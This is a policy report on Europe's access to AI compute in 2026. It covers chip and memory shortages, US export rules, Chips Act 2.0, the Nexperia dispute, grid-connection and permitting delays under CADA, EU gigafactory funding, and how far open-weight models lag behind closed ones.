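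A new wafer factory takes years to build because builders have to finish the cleanroom, a huge dust-free hall, before anyone can install machines. TSMC announced in December 2022 that its second factory in Arizona would make 3-nanometre chips, and it expects production to start in the third quarter of 2027. The company had US subsidies and plenty of customers throughout. The most advanced chip-printing machines come only from ASML, a Dutch company. This gives Europe some bargaining power but doesn't supply it with chips.

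High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor, in stacks of eight or twelve memory chips, so that an accelerator can fetch data fast enough. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. ICLE reports that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times in the latest generation, HBM4. Making more HBM therefore leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while processors stayed at about 13–14%. Europe's last large maker of DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked in HBM, was Qimonda, which became insolvent in 2009.

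Someone then has to join the processor and the memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC can add packaging lines faster than it can build wafer factories, and it roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024. Intel offers an alternative, EMIB. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) identifies an opening for EMIB because CoWoS capacity is short and the process is expensive, partly due to packaging faults that can ruin costly chips.

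Accelerators go into servers, which need switches and network cards to work as one machine. Nvidia and Broadcom supply much of this networking equipment. Its chips come from the same advanced factories as the accelerators, so a buyer that found 10,000 spare accelerators might still have to wait for the parts to connect them.

### The shortage of 2026

The scarcest component has changed from year to year. Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over the whole of 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, so wafer supply was probably not limiting them yet. New accelerators then moved to the 3-nanometre process, where they compete for capacity with phone processors and with one another.

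In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output that year and 86% in 2027, according to figures collected by ICLE. In the same estimates, the hourly price of a one-year Nvidia H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although the chip was by then two generations old. That increase adds about $57 million a year to the bill of a company renting 10,000 of them. Customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September.

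Supply grew over the following months, but demand grew faster. By the second quarter TSMC was making 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, which was still not enough, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In June TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the year's growth in demand "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September capacity was still short for the 3-nanometre process, its 2-nanometre successor and packaging. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple had most of the capacity and that Amazon had recently gained a larger share for its own chips.

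TSMC says it is building at unprecedented speed. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its October investor call (2026), it plans to open 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and again in the first half of 2028, with one in Arizona in between and one in Japan in 2028. It is also converting older production lines and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Even so, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. DIGITIMES (2026) reported on 23 November that demand for TSMC's advanced chips still exceeds what it can make.

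Memory may stay short for longer. SK hynix told investors on 28 October that the shortage could last through 2030, and that long-term contracts covered more than half its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Counting orders still under negotiation, the company considered its HBM and ordinary memory effectively sold out until 2029. Customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Some have reportedly switched from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight to equip more accelerators (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects supply to remain tight in 2028 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판"*).

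These statements come from sellers, who benefit when customers fear running out. Memory is also a cyclical business. SK hynix made a large operating loss in 2023 and had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Ganglani notes that the company's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that delays in building data centres and poor returns would slow AI spending.

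Some evidence suggests that the demand is real. Customers pay SK hynix deposits under their long-term contracts, which makes inflated orders expensive. TSMC sent teams to check whether American data centres had enough power and were far enough along in construction to use the chips their owners were ordering, and concluded that demand exceeded supply. The shortage in 2027 therefore looks fairly certain, since most of the factories that could relieve it will open late that year or afterwards. Forecasts for 2030 are much less reliable. If AI spending did fall sharply, a European government with money set aside could buy capacity cheaply.

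Long contracts also determine who gets the chips while they are scarce. SK hynix has 14 long-term customers, including the largest cloud companies, and usually signs them for five years. Samsung has ten such contracts and is negotiating ten more. Similarly, in the rental market, ICLE describes AI laboratories taking 50 to 100 megawatts for four or five years, often with a hyperscaler guaranteeing the payments. A university or regional cloud company that can plan only as far as its next budget has little chance of competing with these buyers.

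### An example: ordering a 100-megawatt cluster

Suppose a European consortium ordered a 100-megawatt AI cluster in December 2026 and already had a building with enough electricity. The cluster would hold roughly 30,000 to 45,000 recent Nvidia accelerators, depending on the model and how much power the cooling takes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that an AI data centre costs $50–60 billion per gigawatt, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At those prices the consortium would spend $5–6 billion, including about $3.5 billion paid to Nvidia.

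Even a customer at the front of the queue would wait at least half a year, because the wafers spend three or four months in the factory and the suppliers must then package and test the chips, build the racks and ship them. Each accelerator carries eight stacks of HBM, so the cluster needs between 240,000 and 360,000 stacks. If the consortium chose Nvidia's Rubin generation, it would also need a few thousand 3-nanometre wafers.

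That is only a few per cent of TSMC's monthly 3-nanometre output. The consortium would wait mainly because other customers have already contracted for that output, and Nvidia could supply the consortium much sooner by making one of them wait instead. The estimates below are rough and are for late 2026.

| How the consortium buys | Likely wait for the hardware |
|---|---|
| It takes over deliveries from a company whose own project is late | 6 to 12 months |
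| It places a new order with Nvidia or a server maker, without an earlier contract | 12 to 24 months |
| It designs its own accelerator and asks TSMC to make it | 3 to 5 years |

The middle estimate could be too pessimistic. In early April 2026, when the market was already tight, SemiAnalysis expected new systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to be delivered in June or July, a wait of only two or three months. But memory makers have since sold most of their 2027 capacity, and a cluster of this size is harder to supply than a few racks. A very large project would wait even longer and probably receive its chips in batches over several years.

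Europe can buy AI chips, but it is a small customer. The consortium behind Jupiter, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, signed its contract in October 2023 and opened the machine in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia superchips. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, and planned to have it running by the middle of the year. Each project has a fraction of the hardware that the largest US laboratories use.

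A law requiring ministries to use European clouds would not shorten any of these waits. A government could shorten them by guaranteeing a European cloud company's payments for five years, as hyperscalers do for AI laboratories. The company could then sign the sort of contract that suppliers favour, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the chips went unused or prices collapsed.

### Export rules and chip deals

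Commercial terms determine who gets chips first, but the US government decides who may buy them. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 divided the world into three groups. Ten EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were in the trusted group and faced no cap. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the middle group, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government could double its country's allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington.

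The cap limited total processing power, so newer chips used it up faster. One Blackwell chip counted as more than two H100s. The 100-megawatt cluster in the example above would have exceeded Poland's entire three-year allowance, unless its operator had special approval from the US government. The rule also divided the EU's single market, because a German company could buy freely for a site in Leipzig but not for one across the border in Wrocław. The Commission objected, and Poland protested loudly.

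The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. It has since relied on narrower rules, such as the November 2026 rule on chips rented to Chinese companies, and on deals with individual governments. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to models, which treats allies more as customers than as risks. Ordinary European buyers have generally not needed an individual licence for Nvidia's chips, but a later administration could bring the caps back.

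Europe has tried to make its access more dependable through trade diplomacy. In a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of US AI chips for its data centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop the technology from leaking to countries of concern. The United States said it would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

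The promise is weak on both sides because the statement is not a binding contract and sets no deadline for the chips. The Commission does not buy accelerators in such quantities, so the total depends on companies that make their own purchasing decisions. The statement also leaves unclear whether chips that Microsoft or Amazon installs in Europe would count. At Huang's prices, $40 billion would equip a little over one gigawatt of data centers. That is a lot for Europe, but nothing in the statement obliges Nvidia to deliver the chips or TSMC to set aside production capacity for them.

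The undertaking may still have some value. A US official who wanted to cap sales to Poland again would be blocking purchases that the US government itself had asked for, and Nvidia could cite a government document when objecting to the Commerce Department. In exchange, the EU would align its own controls with American ones, which leaves Europe less free to decide whom its data centres serve.

Pax Silica is a wider version of the same bargain. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 as a partnership of friendly countries to secure the AI hardware supply chain, from minerals and energy to factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to join. The Netherlands took part in the launch meeting, and the EU attended as a guest. The founding declaration is political and gives members no right to a certain number of chips.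 Members include the home countries of the two largest HBM makers and of important suppliers of chipmaking equipment, so a country outside the group could be at a disadvantage if the group ever coordinated who gets scarce components.

ICLE's advice to stay close to Washington is sound for the next few years, because no other supplier could replace American designs at scale. But the 17 capped countries were put in the middle group even though they were already US allies or partners and most of them belonged to NATO.

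### What the Chips Act 2.0 could change

If Europe can neither order foreign companies to supply it nor be sure that Washington will let them, it could try to make more chips at home. The EU's first Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, but the Commission's forecast has since fallen to 11.7%. Intel planned the most ambitious project, a pair of advanced factories in Magdeburg with about €10 billion in German subsidies, but cancelled it in July 2025 when it ran short of money and customers.

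The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 alongside CADA in June 2026. The proposal covers common rules on permits for chip factories, emergency powers over chip orders, and a pilot factory. Before it was published, ICLE welcomed the plan for common permit rules and expected the EU to adopt the act in the second quarter of 2027.

Under the first act's emergency powers, the member states can declare a crisis in the Council if a severe shortage threatens critical sectors. The Commission may then require factories with a special status under the act to fill certain orders first, even if that means breaking other contracts. A maker of hospital equipment, for example, could get its chips before a games company.

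Emergency orders from the Commission would work only on factories within the EU's reach. Nobody in Europe makes HBM or 3-nanometre wafers. Intel's factory at Leixlip in Ireland, the most advanced in the EU, makes Intel's own processors. The Commission could use emergency orders to share out chips for cars, power grids and medical devices, where European factories matter a great deal. It could not order TSMC to make more Nvidia chips in Taiwan or SK hynix to break a contract with Amazon. If it tried to redirect chips that foreign customers had ordered from European factories, those customers' governments might do the same to Europe.

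The pilot factory will take longer, and is expected to open between 2030 and 2033. A pilot factory is used to prove that a process works and to train the people who will run it, but it makes few wafers. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14, two generations beyond its 3-nanometre process, in 2028. When the European factory opens, frontier laboratories will probably want chips made with A14 or something newer. In its later brief on the published package, ICLE complains that the semiconductor remedy would arrive only in the 2030s, which is consistent with the timetable.

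Governments can move some chip production. Japan subsidised TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, which went from announcement to mass production in about three years, and TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second one in 2028. The United States got its Arizona factories through subsidies and political pressure. Europe is also getting a TSMC factory, in Dresden, with €5 billion of German aid and production due by the end of 2027. But the factory's finest process is about 12 nanometres, which suits the car and industrial companies that helped pay for it.

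Customers largely explain the difference. Europe's big chip buyers make cars and machines, so a chipmaker building a plant there has little reason to equip it for AI chips. If European cloud companies jointly committed to buying advanced chips for ten years, TSMC or Samsung might build for them. An agreement made in 2027 would produce few chips before the early 2030s, and the wafers might still have to go to Asia for packaging and memory, as TSMC's first Arizona wafers did.

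### Nexperia: legal control without the factory

A split supply chain can limit a state's legal power, as the Dutch government found in 2025. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. It made most of its wafers in Europe, chiefly in Hamburg, and sent about 70% of the chips to China for packaging, mostly at its own plant in Dongguan.

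On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, used a 1952 law that no government had ever applied to a company in this way. The law let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year but left the shares with Wingtech. He said he feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. The Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang and placed almost all the shares under an independent administrator. Court papers later showed that US officials had warned the Dutch that Nexperia might face American export restrictions while Zhang remained in charge.

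China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The Dutch state had legal control of the company, and the courts had removed its chief executive, but the finished chips were in Dongguan. Within weeks, Honda cut production in North America and European carmakers warned of stoppages. Nexperia's headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant had refused to pay for them, so the plant had less and less to package.

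China began to allow some exports in early November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called this a gesture of goodwill. The Enterprise Chamber left its own measures in place, and in February 2026 it ordered a full investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. By then the company had in effect split in two, as the Chinese plant had stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen and was arranging to buy wafers from Chinese suppliers.

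The intervention had some success. Karremans wanted to keep Nexperia's European factories and know-how in Europe, and there is no sign that they left after his order. He may have considered a few weeks of disruption acceptable, but he seems to have underestimated how quickly China could stop chip shipments, and he had no packaging capacity in reserve. Nexperia's other plants, in Malaysia and the Philippines, could not take over most of the work at short notice.

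A shortage of simple chips only partly shows what a shortage of accelerators would do. A carmaker that runs out of five-cent transistors has to stop its assembly line within days or weeks, whereas a data centre that gets no new accelerators can keep using its old ones for years. A region can therefore survive an interruption in AI chip supplies more easily, but it would find replacements much harder to get. Several companies make transistors like Nexperia's, and a carmaker can switch after a few months of testing. TSMC has no equivalent, and a customer would need to redesign a 3-nanometre chip before another company could make it.

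The Dutch minister also had a local company to take control of. No EU government could take over the main suppliers of AI accelerators in the same way, since Nvidia, TSMC and the HBM makers have their headquarters and nearly all their important factories elsewhere. A European state could seize finished chips in a data centre or take over a local designer such as SiPearl, but only TSMC could manufacture that designer's chips. Before relying on any such power, a government should trace the product through each factory, as the Dutch could have done with Nexperia, and find out who could stop it at the next border.

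## Power, permits and capital: what a region's own law can change

A European buyer who obtained accelerators would still need a building with enough electricity to run them. Europe's laws affect the supply of buildings and power much more than the supply of chips, because they determine where companies may build, whom the grid operator connects first and how pension funds may invest. Anyone judging a region's access should therefore ask how much of each physical limit comes from local rules.

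### The shortage of data centres

According to the European Commission's impact assessment for CADA, the EU had 12.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than customers wanted. Without new laws, the Commission expects supply to grow by about 12% a year and demand by 13%. The gap would then reach 19 gigawatts in 2036, or 12 in the slower scenario and 23 in the faster one.

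These figures come from the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), which Technopolis and five other organisations carried out. The study counted known commercial sites and left out companies' private data centres, including most supercomputers. The count, and therefore the gap, covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

Europe's shortage of data-centre space looks real today. Only 7.4% of the space in its main markets is vacant, a record low, and asking prices for small leases have risen by 51% since 2022. The shortage forecast for 2036 is much less certain, because if demand grew by 12% a year instead of 13%, the shortfall would be only about 10 gigawatts.

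The Commission wants CADA to triple capacity within five to seven years. Tripling would take almost ten years at the growth rate the Commission expects without the law. The bill therefore aims to triple capacity three to five years sooner, and its success depends on what currently delays projects.

### Waiting for electricity

The longest delay is usually the grid connection. According to the impact assessment, connecting a new data centre takes three to five years in countries such as Italy and Spain, and seven to ten in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Some projects have faced delays of up to 13 years. A company that takes over an old industrial site with a working connection can start much sooner, but few such sites have enough power for a large AI cluster.

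Some of this delay is physical, because when the lines into a city are full, somebody has to build new lines, substations and transformers. Since 2024, EU law has required grid operators to tell applicants within three months how they are handling a request, but this requirement does not add capacity.

Rules cause the rest. Many grid operators serve applicants in the order they applied, so a developer with no tenant and no building permit can hold a place ahead of a company that is ready to build. The Commission also reports that large cloud companies have bought land and reserved power without building anything. A regulator could free some of that capacity fairly quickly by making applicants prove they are ready or by cancelling unused reservations.

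Ireland shows how much a regulator can decide. Data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2025. Fears of overloading the grid had led to a de facto moratorium on new connections around Dublin, which reportedly stalled €8–10 billion of investment. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centres connect if they provide their own generation or storage. The grid around Dublin had not changed, but companies that could afford to meet this condition could now connect.

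### How much power prices matter

Electricity makes up 40–50% of a data centre's operating costs, and the Commission says European prices are two to three times those in the United States and China. By its figures, industrial electricity prices also vary widely within the EU.

| | Industrial electricity price, € per kWh |
|---|---|
| China | 0.081 |
| United States | 0.090 |
| Finland | 0.101 |
| Sweden | 0.121 |
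| EU average | 0.190 |
| Italy | 0.271 |
| Germany | 0.275 |
| Ireland | 0.296 |

The average EU electricity price is a little over twice the US price. Germany's price is three times the US level, while Finland's is only 12% above it. The European figures are for companies that use up to about 2,000 megawatt-hours a year, and a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power would use more than 400 times as much. Very large customers usually pay less per unit, so Europe's real disadvantage is probably smaller than the one shown in the table.

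Even at the listed prices, electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI cluster. Electricity for a 100-megawatt site would cost about €88 million a year more at the EU average price than in the United States. Over five years, the difference is roughly a tenth of the $5–6 billion cost of building and equipping the site. A cloud company competing on price would notice that, but a government that wants a secure reserve of compute could accept it, and could avoid most of it by building in Finland. A seven-year wait for a grid connection would do far more harm, because a cluster ordered today would be several chip generations old by then.

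National governments can lower electricity taxes and network charges, although somebody else then has to pay for the grid. They have much less control over the price of gas, which often sets the price of power in Germany and Italy.

### What CADA would speed up

CADA would require every member state to designate at least one "data centre acceleration zone". Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the bill gives preference to previously developed land over greenfield sites and attaches sustainability conditions. The state would assess the zone's environmental effects and future energy needs in advance, so that each developer would not have to do so from scratch. The state would also set up a single information point for developers, who today often deal with several uncoordinated authorities.

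In a zone, the authorities would have to decide on a project permit within 12 months of the developer submitting a complete application. The Commission could also designate some data centres as strategic projects, for example because they use new energy-saving technology or serve a region with little capacity. These projects would get priority treatment and easier access to public money.

The 12-month limit does not cover the grid connection. ICLE points out that the bill expressly excludes connection permits from the zone's single procedure and says only that member states "should facilitate" connections. A developer that applied for both a permit and a connection in a zone near Frankfurt at the beginning of 2028 could have its permit by early 2029 but, at today's speeds, would not get electricity until sometime between 2035 and 2038.

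The Commission deliberately left the grid out of COM(2026) 502, arguing that general energy law should deal with the shortage because it also affects factories and housing. It relies instead on the European Grids Package, a separate set of proposals from December 2025, to speed up planning and permits for new lines. The package also includes guidance, which governments could ignore, on how states can reorder their connection queues by how ready a project is and how well it suits the grid. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox says that a model agreement between data-centre operators, energy companies and public authorities was due in the second half of 2026, and that the Commission may consider legislation on the subject.

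ICLE wants to put connection permits under the 12-month limit or give them a separate binding deadline. This would help where officials are slow, but would do little where the power lines are full, which the Commission says is the main cause of the delays. Changing the queue rules and the permits for new power lines seems more promising, since a new line can face years of hearings before construction starts.

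The Commission's forecast for the bill looks too optimistic for the same reason. In its model, an average data centre takes 32 months from planning to operation. A national official who guides projects through the procedures would save six months, and the zones another eight. Capacity in 2036 would then be nearly 20 gigawatts higher than without the law, enough to close the whole gap. But the shortest wait for a grid connection that the Commission reports in the same document is longer than 32 months. Some developers secure power before they start planning, or reuse an old connection, but that is not typical of Frankfurt or Dublin.

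The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) also doubted the modelling. In its second negative opinion, it wrote that the benefits "appear to be over-estimated" and that arbitrary assumptions seemed to drive the results. But its examples mostly concerned the sovereignty rules, and it accepted a revised version in May.

### Objections to giving data centres priority

Data-centre operators like the plan. Of 30 that answered the Commission's consultation, 97% supported faster approval for strategic projects, and their trade association, EUDCA (2026), welcomed the bill within two days. The objections come mainly from other users of the grid.

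Moving a data centre up the queue for a grid connection pushes other users down. In Ireland, campaigners have complained of growing delays in connecting new homes and warned that households will pay for grid upgrades through their bills. The Commission did not estimate how its plan would affect household electricity prices, saying this would require too many unverifiable assumptions. That is a serious omission, because the Commission's bill would involve asking local communities to accept more data centres. A government could partly answer the objection by making operators pay the full cost of the lines they need.

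Grid operators worry about reliability as well as fairness. A large data centre draws power day and night, and several in one city can leave little spare capacity on a cold evening. The Commission replies that data centres could help the grid by using their batteries or delaying less urgent work when supplies run short. This seems realistic for training a model, which can pause for an hour, but less so for a hospital's AI assistant. A connection agreement that requires flexibility would be much more useful to a grid operator than a general promise to be flexible.

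Climate groups such as Beyond Fossil Fuels argue that new data centres could absorb the clean electricity that Europe needs for heating, transport and industry. The Commission's figures partly support this. It expects data centres to use 314 terawatt-hours in 2036 without CADA, up from 99 in 2025, and 408 with nationally run acceleration zones. The extra 94 terawatt-hours is more than Belgium uses in a year, and cumulative carbon emissions would be about 80 million tonnes higher by 2036. Some of that computing would otherwise take place abroad, often on dirtier grids, so global emissions would rise by less. But developers tired of waiting for the grid are considering their own gas turbines, which would raise Europe's emissions further.

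Data centres' water use causes a lot of local opposition, though they account for only about 0.04% of the fresh water that the EU takes from rivers, lakes and the ground. A large new site can still strain the water supply in a dry region. Planners can steer projects elsewhere or require cooling systems that use less water, though these usually use more electricity.

ICLE would go further than the Commission and give data centres in the zones "overriding public interest" status, which EU law already grants to renewable energy projects. This status makes exemptions from environmental rules easier to justify. The case for granting it to data centres is weaker, because a wind farm directly reduces emissions, while a data centre might store hospital records or generate advertisements. If governments want the public to accept this priority, they should probably reserve it for sites that commit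 some capacity to public services or research.

### Who pays for the data centres

Faster permits would also make data centres easier to finance, because investors would wait less time before earning a return. The Commission calculates that its reforms would raise the expected annual return on a typical project from 9.86% to 10.70%. Investors in riskier data-centre projects usually want 10–13%, so some projects that fall just short today would become acceptable. This matters most to medium-sized European operators, since the largest US companies can pay for their buildings out of profits.

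OVHcloud spends far less than the largest American technology companies. Its capital expenditure was €361 million in its 2025 financial year, while Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Google's parent company Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion, and Meta forecast $115–135 billion. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and other spending outside data centres, but most of the increase over 2025 was for AI.

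European law contributes to this gap. National laws on companies, insolvency, tax and pension savings make it harder to raise large sums across the EU. Over the past five years, 58% of the world's data-centre investment went to the United States. CADA does not address this directly. The Commission is relying on the Savings and Investments Union, its long-running plan to connect national capital markets, and in March 2026 it proposed "EU Inc.", an optional company form valid across the EU. ICLE considers that proposal too diluted to help much.

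Better capital markets alone would not produce European hyperscalers. A pension fund lends to a data centre when a reliable customer has promised to rent it for many years, and those customers are mostly American. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European data-centre demand by 2028. Foreign companies could therefore close much of the capacity gap with their own money if they got permits and power. Europe would then have more compute within its borders, though US companies would run it.

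### The AI gigafactories

The EU's main attempt to fund frontier-scale compute is InvestAI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025. It sets aside €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The public money is meant to attract private partners, who would pay for much of the construction and sell part of the capacity.

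By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest from 16 member states. One Spanish proposal, for Móra la Nova in Catalonia, brought together the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS and Nvidia, among others. But ICLE reported in mid-2026 that the bidding had slipped to July and that only about ten serious bidders remained. Only two of the five planned sites looked likely to get funding before 2028.

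A winning consortium would then have to wait for chips, which could take another one or two years. Europe should therefore not count on the gigafactories for much capacity before 2028 or 2029, unless a bidder already has a powered site and a chip contract.

### What €20 billion would buy

The fund's €20 billion is about $23 billion at $1.15 to the euro. That could pay for roughly 0.4 gigawatts of capacity, based on Jensen Huang's estimate of $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Amazon would spend the same amount in six weeks at its planned 2026 rate.

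| | Capacity | Cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| The €20 billion fund, with no private money | 0.4–0.5 GW | $23 billion |
| The fund, if each public euro attracted two private ones | 1.2–1.4 GW | $69 billion |
| Five gigafactories with 100,000 recent Nvidia accelerators each | 1.1–1.7 GW | $55–100 billion |
| The capacity gap in 2025, if all of it were for AI | Almost 3 GW | $150–180 billion |
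| The capacity gap in 2036, if all of it were for AI | 19 GW | $950 billion to $1.1 trillion |

The fund could support all five gigafactories only if private investors contributed well over half the money. They might, because the capacity would be worth a lot in a shortage. But they will want paying customers, and the best customers may not be the universities and small companies that the programme is supposed to help.

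The last two rows probably overstate the cost of closing the gap, since much of the missing capacity is for ordinary computing. The Commission assumes only €3–4 billion for computer hardware per gigawatt of average data-centre capacity, but notes that AI infrastructure can cost ten to thirty times as much as ordinary infrastructure. Ten times that figure would be €30–40 billion, close to the $35 billion per gigawatt that Huang says goes to Nvidia. If a third of the gap in 2036 were for AI, that part would cost $320–380 billion. These figures exclude replacing chips when they become obsolete.

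No EU budget could cover such amounts, but private companies could over a decade. Even the full trillion dollars would come to about $100 billion a year, half of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. European legislators can do more by making it quick and predictable for companies to build data centres than by paying for them.

### Where European law has most effect

Grid connection delays are the strongest argument that jurisdiction matters. A European consortium with money but no earlier contract might wait one or two years for chips, but in Frankfurt it could wait seven to ten years for electricity. European governments and regulators control many of the rules behind the electricity delay.

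| Limit | What European rules could change | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Almost all of the delay | Local opposition, though early consultation can reduce it |
| Grid connection | The order of the queue, unused reservations, permits for new lines | The time needed to make transformers and build lines |
| Electricity price | Taxes, network charges and the choice of site | The world price of gas |
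| Capital | Pension, company and tax law | Investors' willingness to back smaller companies |
| Accelerators | Very little | Foreign production, contracts and export controls |

The last row is the main reason for doubt. At Huang's prices, roughly 60–70% of the money for a new AI data centre goes to Nvidia, and the US government can block the sale of Nvidia's chips. A country could reform its grid and planning laws perfectly and still have no chips to put in its data centres.

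An empty hall with a grid connection is still worth having, because the building and its power supply can last for decades and serve several generations of chips. Power can also help a buyer get chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. A European operator with a powered site would be well placed to take over chip deliveries when another project ran late.

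A government can act on this without waiting for CADA. It can ask its grid operator which large sites have a signed connection agreement and a connection date, and find out which of those have stood unused for more than a year. This would be a much better guide than the total gigawatts developers have announced to how soon the country could run more AI.

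## Open-weight models and home-trained models as a fallback

If every frontier API closed to Europeans, they could still run open-weight models on the accelerators already in the region. On most tests, the best of these models are three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models, which worries many governments. Europe could also train more models of its own, and hardware for the final training run is probably not the hardest part.

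### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a scale from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

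Amazon Ergo scores about the same as Fable 5, the model that the US government withdrew in June. If Fable 5 had never come back, Europeans would have waited a little under five months, until 4 November, for Moonshot to publish the weights of a higher-scoring model.

The lag changes quickly because both sides release models at irregular intervals. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On a separate measure, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it scored 55 in late October, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). US companies had released stronger models in between, though changes to the index may explain part of the increase.

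Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not statistically significantly better on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher.

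*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Epoch AI suspects the difference arises because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for public tests. Developers haven't tuned their models for a ministry's files either, so a ministry that uses an open-weight model can probably expect a lag closer to the longer one.

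Government testers have found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one for hacking and one for visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

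| Source | Test | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months, or 6 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
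| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek account for the majority of the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing weights, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads over a year.

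### The hardware for running one

The accelerators that run a model need enough memory for all its weights. Most large models are now "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token (a word or fragment of a word). This greatly reduces the computation needed, but not the memory. Each weight takes one byte at 8-bit precision, or half a byte if the user compresses the model to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality.

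| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | One good gaming GPU |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | One server with eight recent accelerators |
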